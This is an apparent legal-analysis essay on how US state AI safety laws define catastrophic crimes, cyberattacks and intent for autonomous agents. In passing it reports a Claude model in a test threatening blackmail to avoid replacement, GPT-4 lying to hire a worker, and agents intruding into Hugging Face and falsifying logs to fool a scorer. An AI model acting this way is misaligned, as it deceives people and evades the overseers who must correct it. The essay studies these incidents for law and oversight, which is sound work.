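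For extortion and theft, it can be unclear whether the agent obtains anything of value. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a test in which researchers told a Claude model that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. A person who threatens to reveal a secret unless paid commits extortion, but the model was trying to avoid replacement, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as something of value.

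In another test the committee describes, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision while trying to hire a worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website. It lied to obtain labour, but this was not theft if the worker received the agreed pay.

Copying data is harder to classify as theft. Theft normally deprives the owner of the property, but Hugging Face still had the code that OpenAI's agents copied. California treats some copying of trade secrets as theft, so copying secret source code might qualify even if copying ordinary private data would not. In Counsel Stack's copy, SB 53's definition of property includes "intangible property", but that helps measure the loss and does not change what counts as theft.

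The list includes fraud only as theft by false pretense. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of Illinois's version adds "fraud", but the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly doesn't include it. The difference matters when a lie causes enormous losses without persuading the victims to hand anything over.

### Whose definition applies

The three states now share four crime names, but their criminal codes define them differently. In California, assault is an attempt and requires no injury. In New York, assault crimes generally require an actual injury, and recklessly causing one can be enough. In Illinois, assault means making someone reasonably fear a blow, and the blow itself is a separate crime, battery. If an AI agent drove a truck into sixty people from behind, a literal reader in Illinois could say this was battery and therefore not on the list.

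New York's code also has no general crime called theft or extortion. Under the code, stealing is larceny, and extortion is one form of larceny. The terms in New York's AI safety law don't match the code because the state borrowed California's wording.

Choosing which jurisdiction's definition of a crime to apply is harder when an agent acts across borders. For example, a Chicago shipping company might run an agent on servers in Oregon, using a model from a San Francisco developer, and the agent might injure dockworkers in Rotterdam. A California regulator could use California's definition of assault because it is applying a California act. It could use Dutch law because the injuries happened in the Netherlands, but developers would then need advice on the criminal law of every country where their customers' agents operate. Or it could use the core meaning of assault that most American states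 share.

The US Supreme Court took the last approach in 1990, when it interpreted a federal sentencing law that used the word "burglary" without defining it. The court adopted a generic definition so that the outcome would not depend on what each state called burglary. The same approach suits a clause that three states have copied word for word, and it would prevent the odd result in Illinois, since violent injury is part of what most people mean by assault. All these approaches would usually give the same answer for the theft of a billion dollars or a deliberate mass killing.

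The open references avoided most of this problem because each cited one state's code, whose definitions applied wherever the harm occurred. New York may still be able to fix its current version. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new AI office make rules to implement the act, and the office could use those rules to explain what the crime names and "cyberattack" mean.

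### Serious crimes that are not on the list

Manslaughter is the most important omission. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire. Its equipment had started the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise, California. If an unsupervised AI agent had been in charge of maintenance and made the same mistakes, the deaths and the damage would each have far exceeded SB 53's thresholds. But a human who made those mistakes would have committed manslaughter rather than murder, so the clause would not have covered the fire.

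A killing can also be manslaughter rather than murder because the killer was wrong about the facts. *People v. Blakeley*, a California Supreme Court case, concerned unreasonable self-defence, in which someone kills because they honestly but unreasonably believe they are in danger. That belief rules out malice, so the crime is manslaughter. An agent in charge of a mine's security drones might mistake a crowd of protesting families for an armed attack on the guards and kill sixty people. If the imagined human makes the same mistake, the killing is not one of the four listed crimes.

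Arson can still count when it amounts to murder. In California, anyone who personally kills while committing certain felonies, including arson and kidnapping, is guilty of murder even if they did not mean to kill. A deliberate fire that kills more than fifty people could therefore pass the comparison, but one that destroys $2 billion of empty buildings could not, because nobody dies and nothing is stolen.

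The omission of kidnapping hardly matters, because the threshold counts only deaths, serious injuries and property losses. If an agent locked two hundred people in a building and released them unharmed, the event would not be a catastrophe under SB 53 even if kidnapping were listed. The crime could also be extortion if the agent demanded a ransom, or murder if people died.

Vandalism and the sabotage of infrastructure are more serious gaps. California has crimes that cover damage to power lines, railways and other people's property, but none of them is on the list. Whether an attack counts therefore depends heavily on the method. An agent that breaks into a grid operator's computers and burns out its transformers has carried out a cyberattack, but one that causes an equally long blackout by sending construction robots to cut down the pylons has not.

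Some of these events could still count because the model had evaded the control of its developer or user. This argument would be strong if the agent had disabled a shutdown command before sending the robots, but weaker if the operator had let the agent decide how to act and could have stopped it at any time. Disobeying an instruction is not obviously the same as evading control, and an agent with vague instructions may not have disobeyed any.

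The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have closed part of the gap. It counted serious and violent felonies, including voluntary manslaughter and arson, so it would have covered the mine but probably not the mistakes behind the Camp Fire.

### What counts as a cyberattack

Common definitions of "cyberattack" differ on whether an operation qualifies by its purpose or its effects. NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes a definition that covers attacks meant to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control a computing environment, to corrupt data or to steal controlled information. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by international lawyers to how international law applies online, uses the term only for operations that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects.

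The Hugging Face intrusion fits NIST's definition, because the agents set out to take information they had no right to. It is not an attack under the *Tallinn Manual*'s definition, which excludes most spying. That narrower definition makes sense in the law of war, where an attack triggers special rules. It suits SB 53 poorly because the act has a separate threshold for harm, so there is no need to read a harm requirement into "cyberattack" as well.

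A harder question is whether an attack needs a hostile purpose. Requiring one would exclude the kind of incident the clause seems designed for, in which an agent harms outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses that the agents' behaviour "was not motivated by malicious intent". The agents were trying to get a high score on a test. Burglary doesn't require hostility either, since a burglar who needs money for rent may have nothing against the householder.

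The structure of the clause supports this reading, because it exempts cyberattacks from the crime comparison. If a regulator had to find malice before calling something a cyberattack, it would again have to judge the offender's state of mind, only because of one undefined word.

The term "attack" must still exclude some incidents. An agent that books train tickets might send so many requests that the railway's website crashes. The result looks like that of a common form of attack, but the site was open to the public and the agent was using it for its normal purpose. Computer-crime law draws this line better than a test of hostility would, because it depends on whether someone had permission and whether they acted deliberately.

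The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. It also punishes people who intentionally cause unauthorised damage by knowingly sending code or commands. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access they know is unauthorised. A later section covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the person intends the impairment or is reckless about it. None of these offences requires malice. They probably would not cover the ticket agent, because it had permission to use the site and was not trying to crash it.

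The Hugging Face intrusion would probably violate the American act if a human had done it, but Mishcon de Reya doubts that section 1 of the British act would apply, because it requires intent, "which does not appear to be the case here". This doubt makes sense for OpenAI, which did not intend the break-in. It is much weaker if the test is whether the same act would be a crime if a human did it, because a human who used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers would obviously intend to get in and know that they had no permission. The agents' actions would probably be a crime in both countries if a human had done them, and the two laws probably differ only on whether anyone at OpenAI could be guilty.

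Permission is a less useful test for insiders, and many AI agents are insiders. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An agent with a valid login may be in a similar position when it copies files for a reason its operator would never have approved. Deliberate damage is different, because permission to use a system does not normally include permission to damage it.

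A workable definition for SB 53 would therefore cover deliberately entering, damaging or disrupting a computer system without permission. This would include the Hugging Face intrusion and exclude the ticket agent. The definition would still need some account of what it means for software to act deliberately, but a test of malice would require much more.

SB 1047 did not define "cyberattack" either, but the definition mattered less because that item covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Other hacking could still count through the open reference, since California's Penal Code includes computer crimes.

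### Five events compared

In each event in the table, an agent acts without human oversight and does enough harm to meet the threshold. The imagined human has the purpose and knowledge described, and the agent has not evaded anyone's control.

| Event | SB 53's closed list | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends robots to burn down a rival's empty warehouses | Does not count | Counts: arson | Counts: arson |
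| Breaks into a power company's network and destroys its transformers | Counts: cyberattack | Counts: attack on critical infrastructure, and a computer crime | Counts: computer crime |
| Uses its own login at a cloud company to wipe a competitor's files | Open to argument | Counts: computer crime | Probably counts |
| Skips checks on hospitals' oxygen supply, with gross carelessness but no awareness of danger, and patients die | Does not count | Counts: involuntary manslaughter | Counts: criminally negligent homicide |
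| Places fake orders for wheat to move the price, and other traders lose money | Open to argument | Open to argument | Probably counts: scheme to defraud |

The open references cover more, but the wheat trades show that they also have limits. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is a federal crime, but California's Penal Code has no specific offence for it. The state's main securities offences are in a different code, so SB 1047's reference would have missed those too. The trades might be theft by false pretense if a fake order is a false statement and the other traders handed over money because of it. The same argument could be made under SB 53. New York's penal law has a broader offence of running a scheme to defraud several people, which fits the trades better.

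Whether the computer crimes in the table count depends on a small point of interpretation. Both open references were limited to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", but several computer crimes in California and New York require the offender to act knowingly. A developer's lawyer could argue that these crimes don't count because the list omits knowledge. A court would probably reject this, because acting knowingly is normally more blameworthy than acting recklessly, and it would make no sense to count reckless hacking but exclude knowing hacking.

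### Certainty against coverage

The best argument for a closed list is fair notice. A developer that must assess and report catastrophic risks should be able to tell which risks the law covers. Engineers can plan tests around theft, killing and hacking, but not sensibly around every offence in a criminal code, many of which are unrelated to anything an AI model might do. The argument was stronger against SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, because both included bans on dangerous releases.

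An open reference, however, makes it more certain what each crime means, because it points to a named code with detailed definitions and, in California, more than a century of court decisions. SB 53's closed list includes assault but does not define it. The list does settle which crimes count, which an open reference leaves uncertain.

An open reference to a whole criminal code covers more crimes than a short list. Nobody can predict all the ways in which an unsupervised agent might cause a disaster, and the warehouse fire shows how easily a short list misses one. An open reference can also include crimes that legislators add to the code later, such as the ransomware provision that California added to its extortion laws in 2016. Under SB 53, a new kind of crime counts only if it fits one of the existing names or legislators amend the act, and the three states would have to act together to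 keep their definitions identical. With an open reference, however, a legislature could accidentally change the reach of its AI law when it revises its criminal code for another reason.

An open reference to crimes also needs a filter. The harm threshold excludes shoplifting and graffiti, but a trivial offence can occasionally have enormous consequences. An agent that schedules freight might mistakenly send a slightly overweight lorry across a bridge because of a paperwork error, and the bridge, which has a hidden defect, might then collapse under the evening traffic. Exceeding the weight limit may be an offence even if the driver did not know the weight. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any crime, so the damage could have counted. The filter in the final bill excluded crimes like this, where the harm was accidental.

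A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, refers to any "criminal offense that requires intent, recklessness, or negligence" without naming a criminal code. Negligence may be only slightly broader than gross negligence in practice, because Illinois's criminal code defines it as a substantial departure from reasonable care.

The definition in SB 3444 also has the opposite effect from the one in SB 1047. Under SB 3444, a developer that publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follows the protocol, is not liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Including more crimes in the definition therefore protects such a developer from liability for more disasters.

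For a law about reporting, a longer list tied to a named criminal code would probably work better than either approach. Adding arson, manslaughter and the intentional destruction of property would cover the fire, the oxygen supply and the deleted files, and the list would still be short enough for developers to plan around. Manslaughter would be the most contentious addition, because it would cover deaths an agent caused through something like gross carelessness, without intending to hurt anyone. Those are also among the deaths a safety regulator would most want to hear about.

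## Intent, recklessness and gross negligence in an AI system

Almost every crime that these laws cover requires a mental state. SB 53 includes mental states through the four crimes it names, while SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act named intent, recklessness and gross negligence directly. None of the legislatures explained how a computer program could have any of these mental states. A regulator could assume the mental state, look for something like it in the AI system, replace it with a standard of conduct, or use the state of mind of the system's developer or user. These four readings can lead to opposite answers about the same event.

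### What the three terms mean

Suppose a foreman demolishes a block of flats and kills a squatter inside. If the foreman wanted the squatter dead, that is intent. If the foreman saw a light in a window, realised someone might be inside and went ahead anyway, that is recklessness. If it never occurred to the foreman to look, that is negligence, and gross negligence if the lapse was bad enough.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) collects the legal definitions of intent. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, people act purposely when a result is their "conscious object" and knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain". English lawyers call the second state oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. For example, someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die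 but knows that they will.

A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Recklessness is therefore partly subjective, because the person must be aware of the risk, and partly objective, because whether taking it was acceptable depends on an outside standard.

Gross negligence, like recklessness, is judged against how a reasonable person would act, but it does not require awareness of the risk. New York's penal law does not use the term. Its lowest mental state is criminal negligence, which means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk when that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The first RAISE Act borrowed "gross negligence" from SB 1047, so a developer's lawyer could have argued that no New York crime requires it. A court would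 probably have treated the two terms as equivalent, since New York's definition of criminal negligence includes the word "gross". In California, the two terms mean much the same thing.

### A buyer that lies

A biscuit maker tells an AI agent to buy flour for its factories as cheaply as possible, and nobody checks the agent's work. The agent finds that mills give famine relief charities a steep discount. It tells hundreds of mills that the flour is going to refugee camps, and they sell it flour well below the market price. Suppose the mills lose more than $1 billion, so that the size of the harm is not in doubt.

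A human buyer who did this deliberately would be guilty of theft by false pretense. The closest civil wrong in English law is deceit, which has four parts, according to a 1941 judgment that Ashton cites. Someone states something as fact, knows it is false and intends the victim to act on it, and the victim does so and suffers a loss. Emails and invoices can prove the statement and the loss. Knowledge and intention are mental states, and the four readings differ over how to establish them.

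### Assuming the guilty mind

The simplest approach, used in the June 2024 drafts of SB 1047, was to imagine a human who already had the mental state the crime requires. Here that human knows the flour is for biscuits and means to cheat the mills, so the loss counts and the regulator does not have to study the model.

The obvious objection is that assuming a guilty mind makes the crime comparison circular, since the comparison is supposed to separate conduct that resembles a crime from conduct that resembles an accident. Suppose the agent's instructions had not mentioned factories, and it told the mills that the biscuit maker was a charity because an outdated company record listed it as one. A human who said this knowing it was false would be committing theft, so the agent's mistake would count as theft. By the same logic, nearly every death that an unsupervised agent causes would count as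 murder, because we can almost always imagine someone doing the same thing on purpose.

A defender could reply that SB 53 punishes nobody for meeting the definition, and that the mills have lost their money either way. The conduct element also still excludes some behavior, since hard haggling alone would not have been theft, whatever the agent's state of mind.

This is a reasonable defence of a broad reporting duty, but it fits the text of SB 53 badly. The law lists murder but not manslaughter, and the two differ mainly in the killer's mental state. If regulators always assumed the worst mental state, "murder" would cover almost any killing, and leaving out manslaughter would have no effect.

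### Looking for intent in the system

A regulator could instead look for functional intent, treating intent as something that shapes behaviour rather than as a feeling. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an intention consists largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. Developers arguably try to train such dispositions into their models. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the problem of machine autonomy disappears once lawyers understand intent "functionally rather than metaphysically".

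Ashton turns the legal definitions into conditions that an investigator could check. An agent directly intends a result if it meets all four:

- It could have acted differently.
- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had other options that it could foresee were less likely to cause it.

The flour agent meets these conditions for intending the discount. It could have paid the full price, it could see the mills' invoices, and it predicted that the lie would work. It also intended the mills' false belief, because Ashton counts any step necessary to an intended result as intended. This follows a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt an official.

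The second half of the last condition is too broad. Ashton defends it by saying that courts infer an aim from acts such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head. But a driver who speeds past a school can foresee that driving slowly would be less likely to kill a child. If the driver kills one, the definition seems to make the death intended, though most lawyers would call it reckless.

Ashton also defines oblique intent, under which a side effect counts as intended if the agent is almost certain that it will follow from the action, or from the result the agent wants. If a bomb on an airliner has only a small chance of exploding, the bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because they are nearly certain if the bomb goes off. Similarly, the flour agent obliquely intends the mills' losses even if it expects only one mill in twenty to believe it.

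### A causal definition of intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent mathematically. It models the agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, in which some effects have a utility, a number for how good they are for the agent. It builds the definition in three steps.

An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose the discount is worth 10 to the flour agent and the risk of exposure reduces that by 1, so lying is worth 9 and honesty 0. If the agent were certain to get the discount even by being honest, honesty would be worth 10 and it would have no reason to lie. It therefore intended to get the discount. If the mills were instead certain to lose the same amount of money in a flood, honesty would still be worth 0 and the agent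 would still lie, so it did not intend the mills' losses.

The lie may bring faster delivery as well as the discount. An agent that was certain of the discount might still lie to get the faster delivery, or vice versa, so testing each outcome separately would suggest that it intended neither. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes. If honesty would be just as good for the agent when it was certain of both outcomes, it intended both. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes irrelevant effects such as thank-you letters from the mills.

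**Circumstances.** Some mills may be giving every buyer the charity price that week. The lie makes no difference at those mills, so the agent did not intentionally cause their discounts. The definition therefore also picks out the smallest set of circumstances in which the outcome gave the agent a reason to act.

In the full version, the agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing its actions, and could have followed another policy, π′. It intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if

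expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held fixed in W,

where "held fixed" means that Y turns out as it would have under π, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality.

An investigator usually cannot see an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the investigator fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its situation changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

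The behavioural test is harder to interpret with real models. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance, which seems right. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

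The causal definition also leaves out oblique intent. The airliner bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths under this definition, because the insurance money was the only reason for the bomb. This is a serious gap for a law about catastrophes. Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as a goal.

### Knowledge, and the charge of anthropomorphism

Neither definition shows whether the agent knew it was lying, because a real charity also wants the mills to believe it is a charity. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a rule that an AI system "knows" any information that someone entered into it while it was running. The agent's instructions mentioned factories, so under this rule it knew that the flour was not for refugees. With only the outdated record, it would not have known.

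Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that evaluators measure a system's intent by rating it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), commitment over time and coherence, and averaging the five ratings. A system for drafting contracts might score about 3.0, in the second-highest of five levels. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might behave differently while evaluators are scoring it. Because the score describes a system rather than a particular act, the flour agent would get the same score whether it lied or repeated an error in good faith. The test therefore could not settle the crime comparison, though it could help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent.

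Some critics think it is a mistake to look for intent in software. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) warns that words such as "learn" and "memorize" are technical terms when applied to a model, which has no intent or feeling. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law's purpose is to protect life and liberty, not to establish the metaphysical truth about machines. Courts already attribute intent to companies, whatever philosophers think of the practice. A critic could answer that a company's intent comes from the people who work there. Ashton considers this objection and points out that crows plan ahead and make hooks to catch grubs, so intent does not seem to need a human mind.

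Another objection is that no system could fail the test. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition may attribute intent to "a very broad range of systems". A thermostat would stop heating a room that was certain to stay warm, so under this test it intends to warm the room. They respond that the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The objection matters less for the comparison with crimes, because intending to warm a room is not a crime. A regulator needs to find the particular intention that theft or murder requires, and most software would not have it.

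### Holding the system to a standard of conduct

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They propose that the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

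They argue that the main reason the law examines what a person actually thought is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker understood the effect of the words, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. A program has no such freedom to protect, and it does not hold back lawful speech out of fear of prosecution.

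Under the presumption, the flour agent intended the mills to believe it and lose money, since anyone could foresee both. The outdated record would probably not help the company either, because a reasonable buyer would notice that a biscuit maker is not a charity. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. A man built a haystack beside his neighbour's land despite repeated warnings about fire, and it caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. He said he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court still held him to the standard of a reasonable person. Rane argues that erratic behaviour should not excuse an AI model or the people who run it, because everyone knows that models behave erratically.

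The House of Lords applied this presumption to a human defendant in 1960, holding that a killer intended the natural consequences of the act, but this soon ceased to be the law. Ashton reports that the presumption had blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. It would blur the same line in SB 53. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the line protects human defendants from punishment they do not deserve, and that no one proposes to imprison an AI system.

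It is also unclear what the agent's conduct should be compared with. Rane notes that some models are valuable because they find solutions no human would, and that ideas of reasonable conduct vary from place to place. For example, a model built in America to detect poachers in African parks might flag a farmer who was shooting a predator to protect livestock. Courts could instead compare the agent with a reasonable algorithm, but they have little experience of what a competent algorithm should notice.

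Ayres and Balkin were also answering a different question from the one in SB 53, namely when people should pay for harm that AI causes. Their main examples are defamation and copyright. If the biscuit maker had tested its agent thoroughly, it might have met their standard of reasonable care and owed the mills nothing, even though the agent had lied to them. The presumption of intent is therefore more useful than the standard of care for the crime comparison.

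### Borrowing a human's state of mind

A regulator could also look at what the agent's user or developer intended. The manager at the biscuit maker wanted cheap flour. Neither the manager nor the developer knew about the refugee camps or meant to cheat anyone, so the loss would not count.

Under this reading, the autonomous-conduct clause would add little to existing law. The clause covers harm that happens without meaningful human oversight, and in most such cases no human had the necessary intention. It would mainly apply to a manager who ordered the fraud and then left the agent to carry it out, and that manager is already guilty of theft under ordinary law.

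Several proposals instead use human states of mind to decide who should be liable. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three models of criminal liability from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy.

Under the perpetrator-via-another model, the AI is an innocent agent, like a dog that attacks on its owner's command, and the person who instructed it is guilty. The biscuit maker's manager did not instruct the AI to lie, so this model does not apply.

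Under natural-probable-consequence liability, a programmer or user can be guilty if they knew that an offence was a natural and probable result of how they built or used the system. In Hallevy's example, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory identified a worker as a threat to its task and killed him by pushing him into a machine. Kingston thinks that when someone built the system for a lawful purpose, it may be impossible to prosecute crimes requiring knowledge this way, but that crimes of negligence could still be prosecuted. A theft charge over the flour would probably fail.

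Under direct liability, the AI system itself commits the act and has the mental state. This is easy to apply to speeding, which requires no mental state, but theft again raises the problem of finding intent in the system.

At the workshop that Cooper and colleagues describe, a participant pointed out that the same problem arises if the system is treated as an employee and its user is held responsible for its wrongs.

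A court did use the programmer's state of mind in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a commercial dispute that Ashton discusses. A cryptocurrency exchange lost access to its market data, and trading programs made deals at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the deals and argued that they were void because of a mistake. Because the winning side's program always gave the same output for the same input, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what its programmer had known when writing it months earlier. The exchange's argument failed because it could not show that the programmer knew the price would be accepted only by mistake. This method would be of little use for the flour agent, because its behaviour came from training and nobody wrote an instruction to pose as a charity.

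Mukherjee and Chang designed their 2026 proposal, Operational Agency, for systems like this. It uses three features of the system as evidence. Persistence in pursuing goals substitutes for intent, the ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and safety features for a standard of care. A diagram then shows how developers, users and other AI systems influenced the result, so that a court can divide the blame among the humans. If an agent pursued low prices relentlessly and had no check against false statements, that would be evidence against whoever configured it. The mills could use this evidence in a lawsuit, but it would establish human fault without settling whether the agent's own conduct amounted to intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

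In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people. The flour agent might pay unsuspecting drivers to collect the flour in vans marked with a relief agency's logo. Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and hired workers who take commonly known risks. Users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit a separate offence based on intent. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. These rules would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they do not help with the crime comparison, because none of SB 53's four crimes is a strict liability offence.

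### Where the four readings differ

The table applies each reading to four versions of the flour case. The column for the objective standard uses Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent.

| What happened | Assumed guilty mind | Functional intent | Objective standard | Human's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has information that the flour is for biscuits, and lies to get the discount | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
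| The agent repeats an outdated record that lists the company as a charity | Counts | Does not count | Probably counts | Does not count |
| The agent relies on a forged charity certificate that would have fooled any careful buyer | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| A manager orders the lie and leaves the agent to carry it out | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing whichever approach best protects society. For a reporting law, this supports assuming the guilty mind, since an unnecessary report about an honest mistake does far less harm than a missed report about a billion-dollar fraud. But functional intent fits SB 53's wording better. It separates lies from mistakes, as the crime of theft does, and does not require a human culprit. It should include Ashton's oblique intent, so that an agent that knows its plan will kill people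 is not excluded from the clause merely because their deaths were not its goal.

### Why recklessness is harder to transfer than negligence

Suppose the flour agent saves more money by telling the mills to skip their usual test for a poisonous mould, and more than fifty people die after eating the biscuits. To show negligence, a regulator only has to compare what the agent did with what a careful buyer would have done. A careful buyer would not tell the mills to skip a safety test, so the regulator does not need to know what was happening inside the model.

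To prove recklessness, the regulator must also show that the agent was aware of the risk, which takes more than having information about it. A human buyer who learned about mould in a food safety course twenty years ago, but gave it no thought that day, is careless but not reckless. A large language model can probably explain the dangers of mould if asked, because its training data discusses them often. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a system might also count as knowing information that appears often in its training data. If that rule applied to risks, a large model would count as aware of almost every well-known danger, and almost all of its careless acts would be reckless.

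Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a reckless agent from one that never considered the risk. One test is to make the outcome certain to happen anyway, which changes the behaviour of an agent that intends it. Neither a reckless agent nor one that never considered the risk wants the deaths, so making them certain would not give either a reason to act differently. An investigator could instead warn the agent about the mould and see whether it still skipped the safety test. That would show whether it disregards risks it has been told about, but not whether it was aware of this one at the time.

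Awareness of a risk can be easier to establish in software than in a person if the software calculates the probability of each result, because investigators can read that probability. But Ashton points out that some systems never predict the results of their actions. They learn by trial and error which actions score well. These systems can be negligent by an objective standard, but it is hard to see what would count as their being aware of a risk.

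For both recklessness and criminal negligence, it is hard to decide how much risk is too much. Ashton notes that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone, and that automation makes small risks add up. If each order of untested flour has an independent 0.5% chance of poisoning someone, the chance of at least one poisoning in 1,000 orders is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. A human buyer might place a few dozen orders a year, while an agent could place a thousand in an afternoon. It would make sense to judge the agent's risk across all its orders, since it applied the same policy to each.

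Whether the poisonings count could depend on whether the agent was reckless or negligent. Under the first RAISE Act, they could have counted as criminally negligent homicide even if the agent had never considered the mould. Under SB 53, they would have to amount to murder, which requires at least a conscious disregard for human life. The deaths would probably count under that standard if the agent predicted that people might die and skipped the safety test anyway, but not if it never considered the risk, however careless it was.

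## Evidence of what an AI system was aiming at

Investigators need evidence to establish whether an agent predicted a death, or knew that what it told a victim was false. Suppose an agent at a bank moves $2 billion of customers' deposits into an account that only the agent uses. It would be theft if a human did this to keep the money from its owners, but not if they mistook the account for one of the bank's own reserves. The transfer looks the same either way, so an investigator needs other evidence. An AI agent usually leaves more of this evidence than a human suspect does.

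### Logs and messages

An action log records the commands an agent ran and the files it opened. At the bank, the log might show that the agent had opened the list of reserve accounts a minute before the transfer, and that the account involved was not on the list. That would show what information the agent had, but not how the agent interpreted it.

Concealment is often the strongest evidence in a log of what an agent was aiming at. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's boundaries, and by what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. But what concealment shows depends on whom the agent was hiding from. The Hugging Face agents that falsified records were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. This shows that they expected the scorer to disqualify them, but not that they knew they were committing a crime.

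Logs can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts that METR reviewed after the Hugging Face intrusion were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had restarted. Given these gaps and the false entries that agents had inserted, a log is much better evidence if the agent could not change it.

Messages between agents show what each agent was told, and so had a chance to know. During the same incident, one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both were working among agents that were breaking into computers, so the exchange is good evidence that they could recognise improper access and refrain from it.

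Messages are harder to use as evidence when it is unclear who wrote them or what they mean. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and many messages were in a shorthand that METR struggled to interpret. METR's AI reviewers also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One reviewer described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive.

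### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can read like a confession, as when one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

A model's written reasoning can be persuasive without describing what produced its behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns. The paper counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision.

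Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the output of a model that uses the hint mentions doing so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which the output of reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that the bank agent knew the money belonged to customers. Suppose also that an agent that knew this would mention it in its reasoning 20% of the time, and that an agent that did not know never would. If the reasoning does not mention the customers, the probability that the agent knew falls only from 50% to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%, so the omission is weak evidence that the agent did not know. The 20% figure comes from test questions and might be quite different for a bank transfer, but there is no good reason to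 assume it would be close to 100%.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable in some settings than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A theft that takes thirty planned steps should therefore leave better evidence than a single yes-or-no decision. The paper also cites findings that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and researchers have found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings as well as in tests with planted hints.

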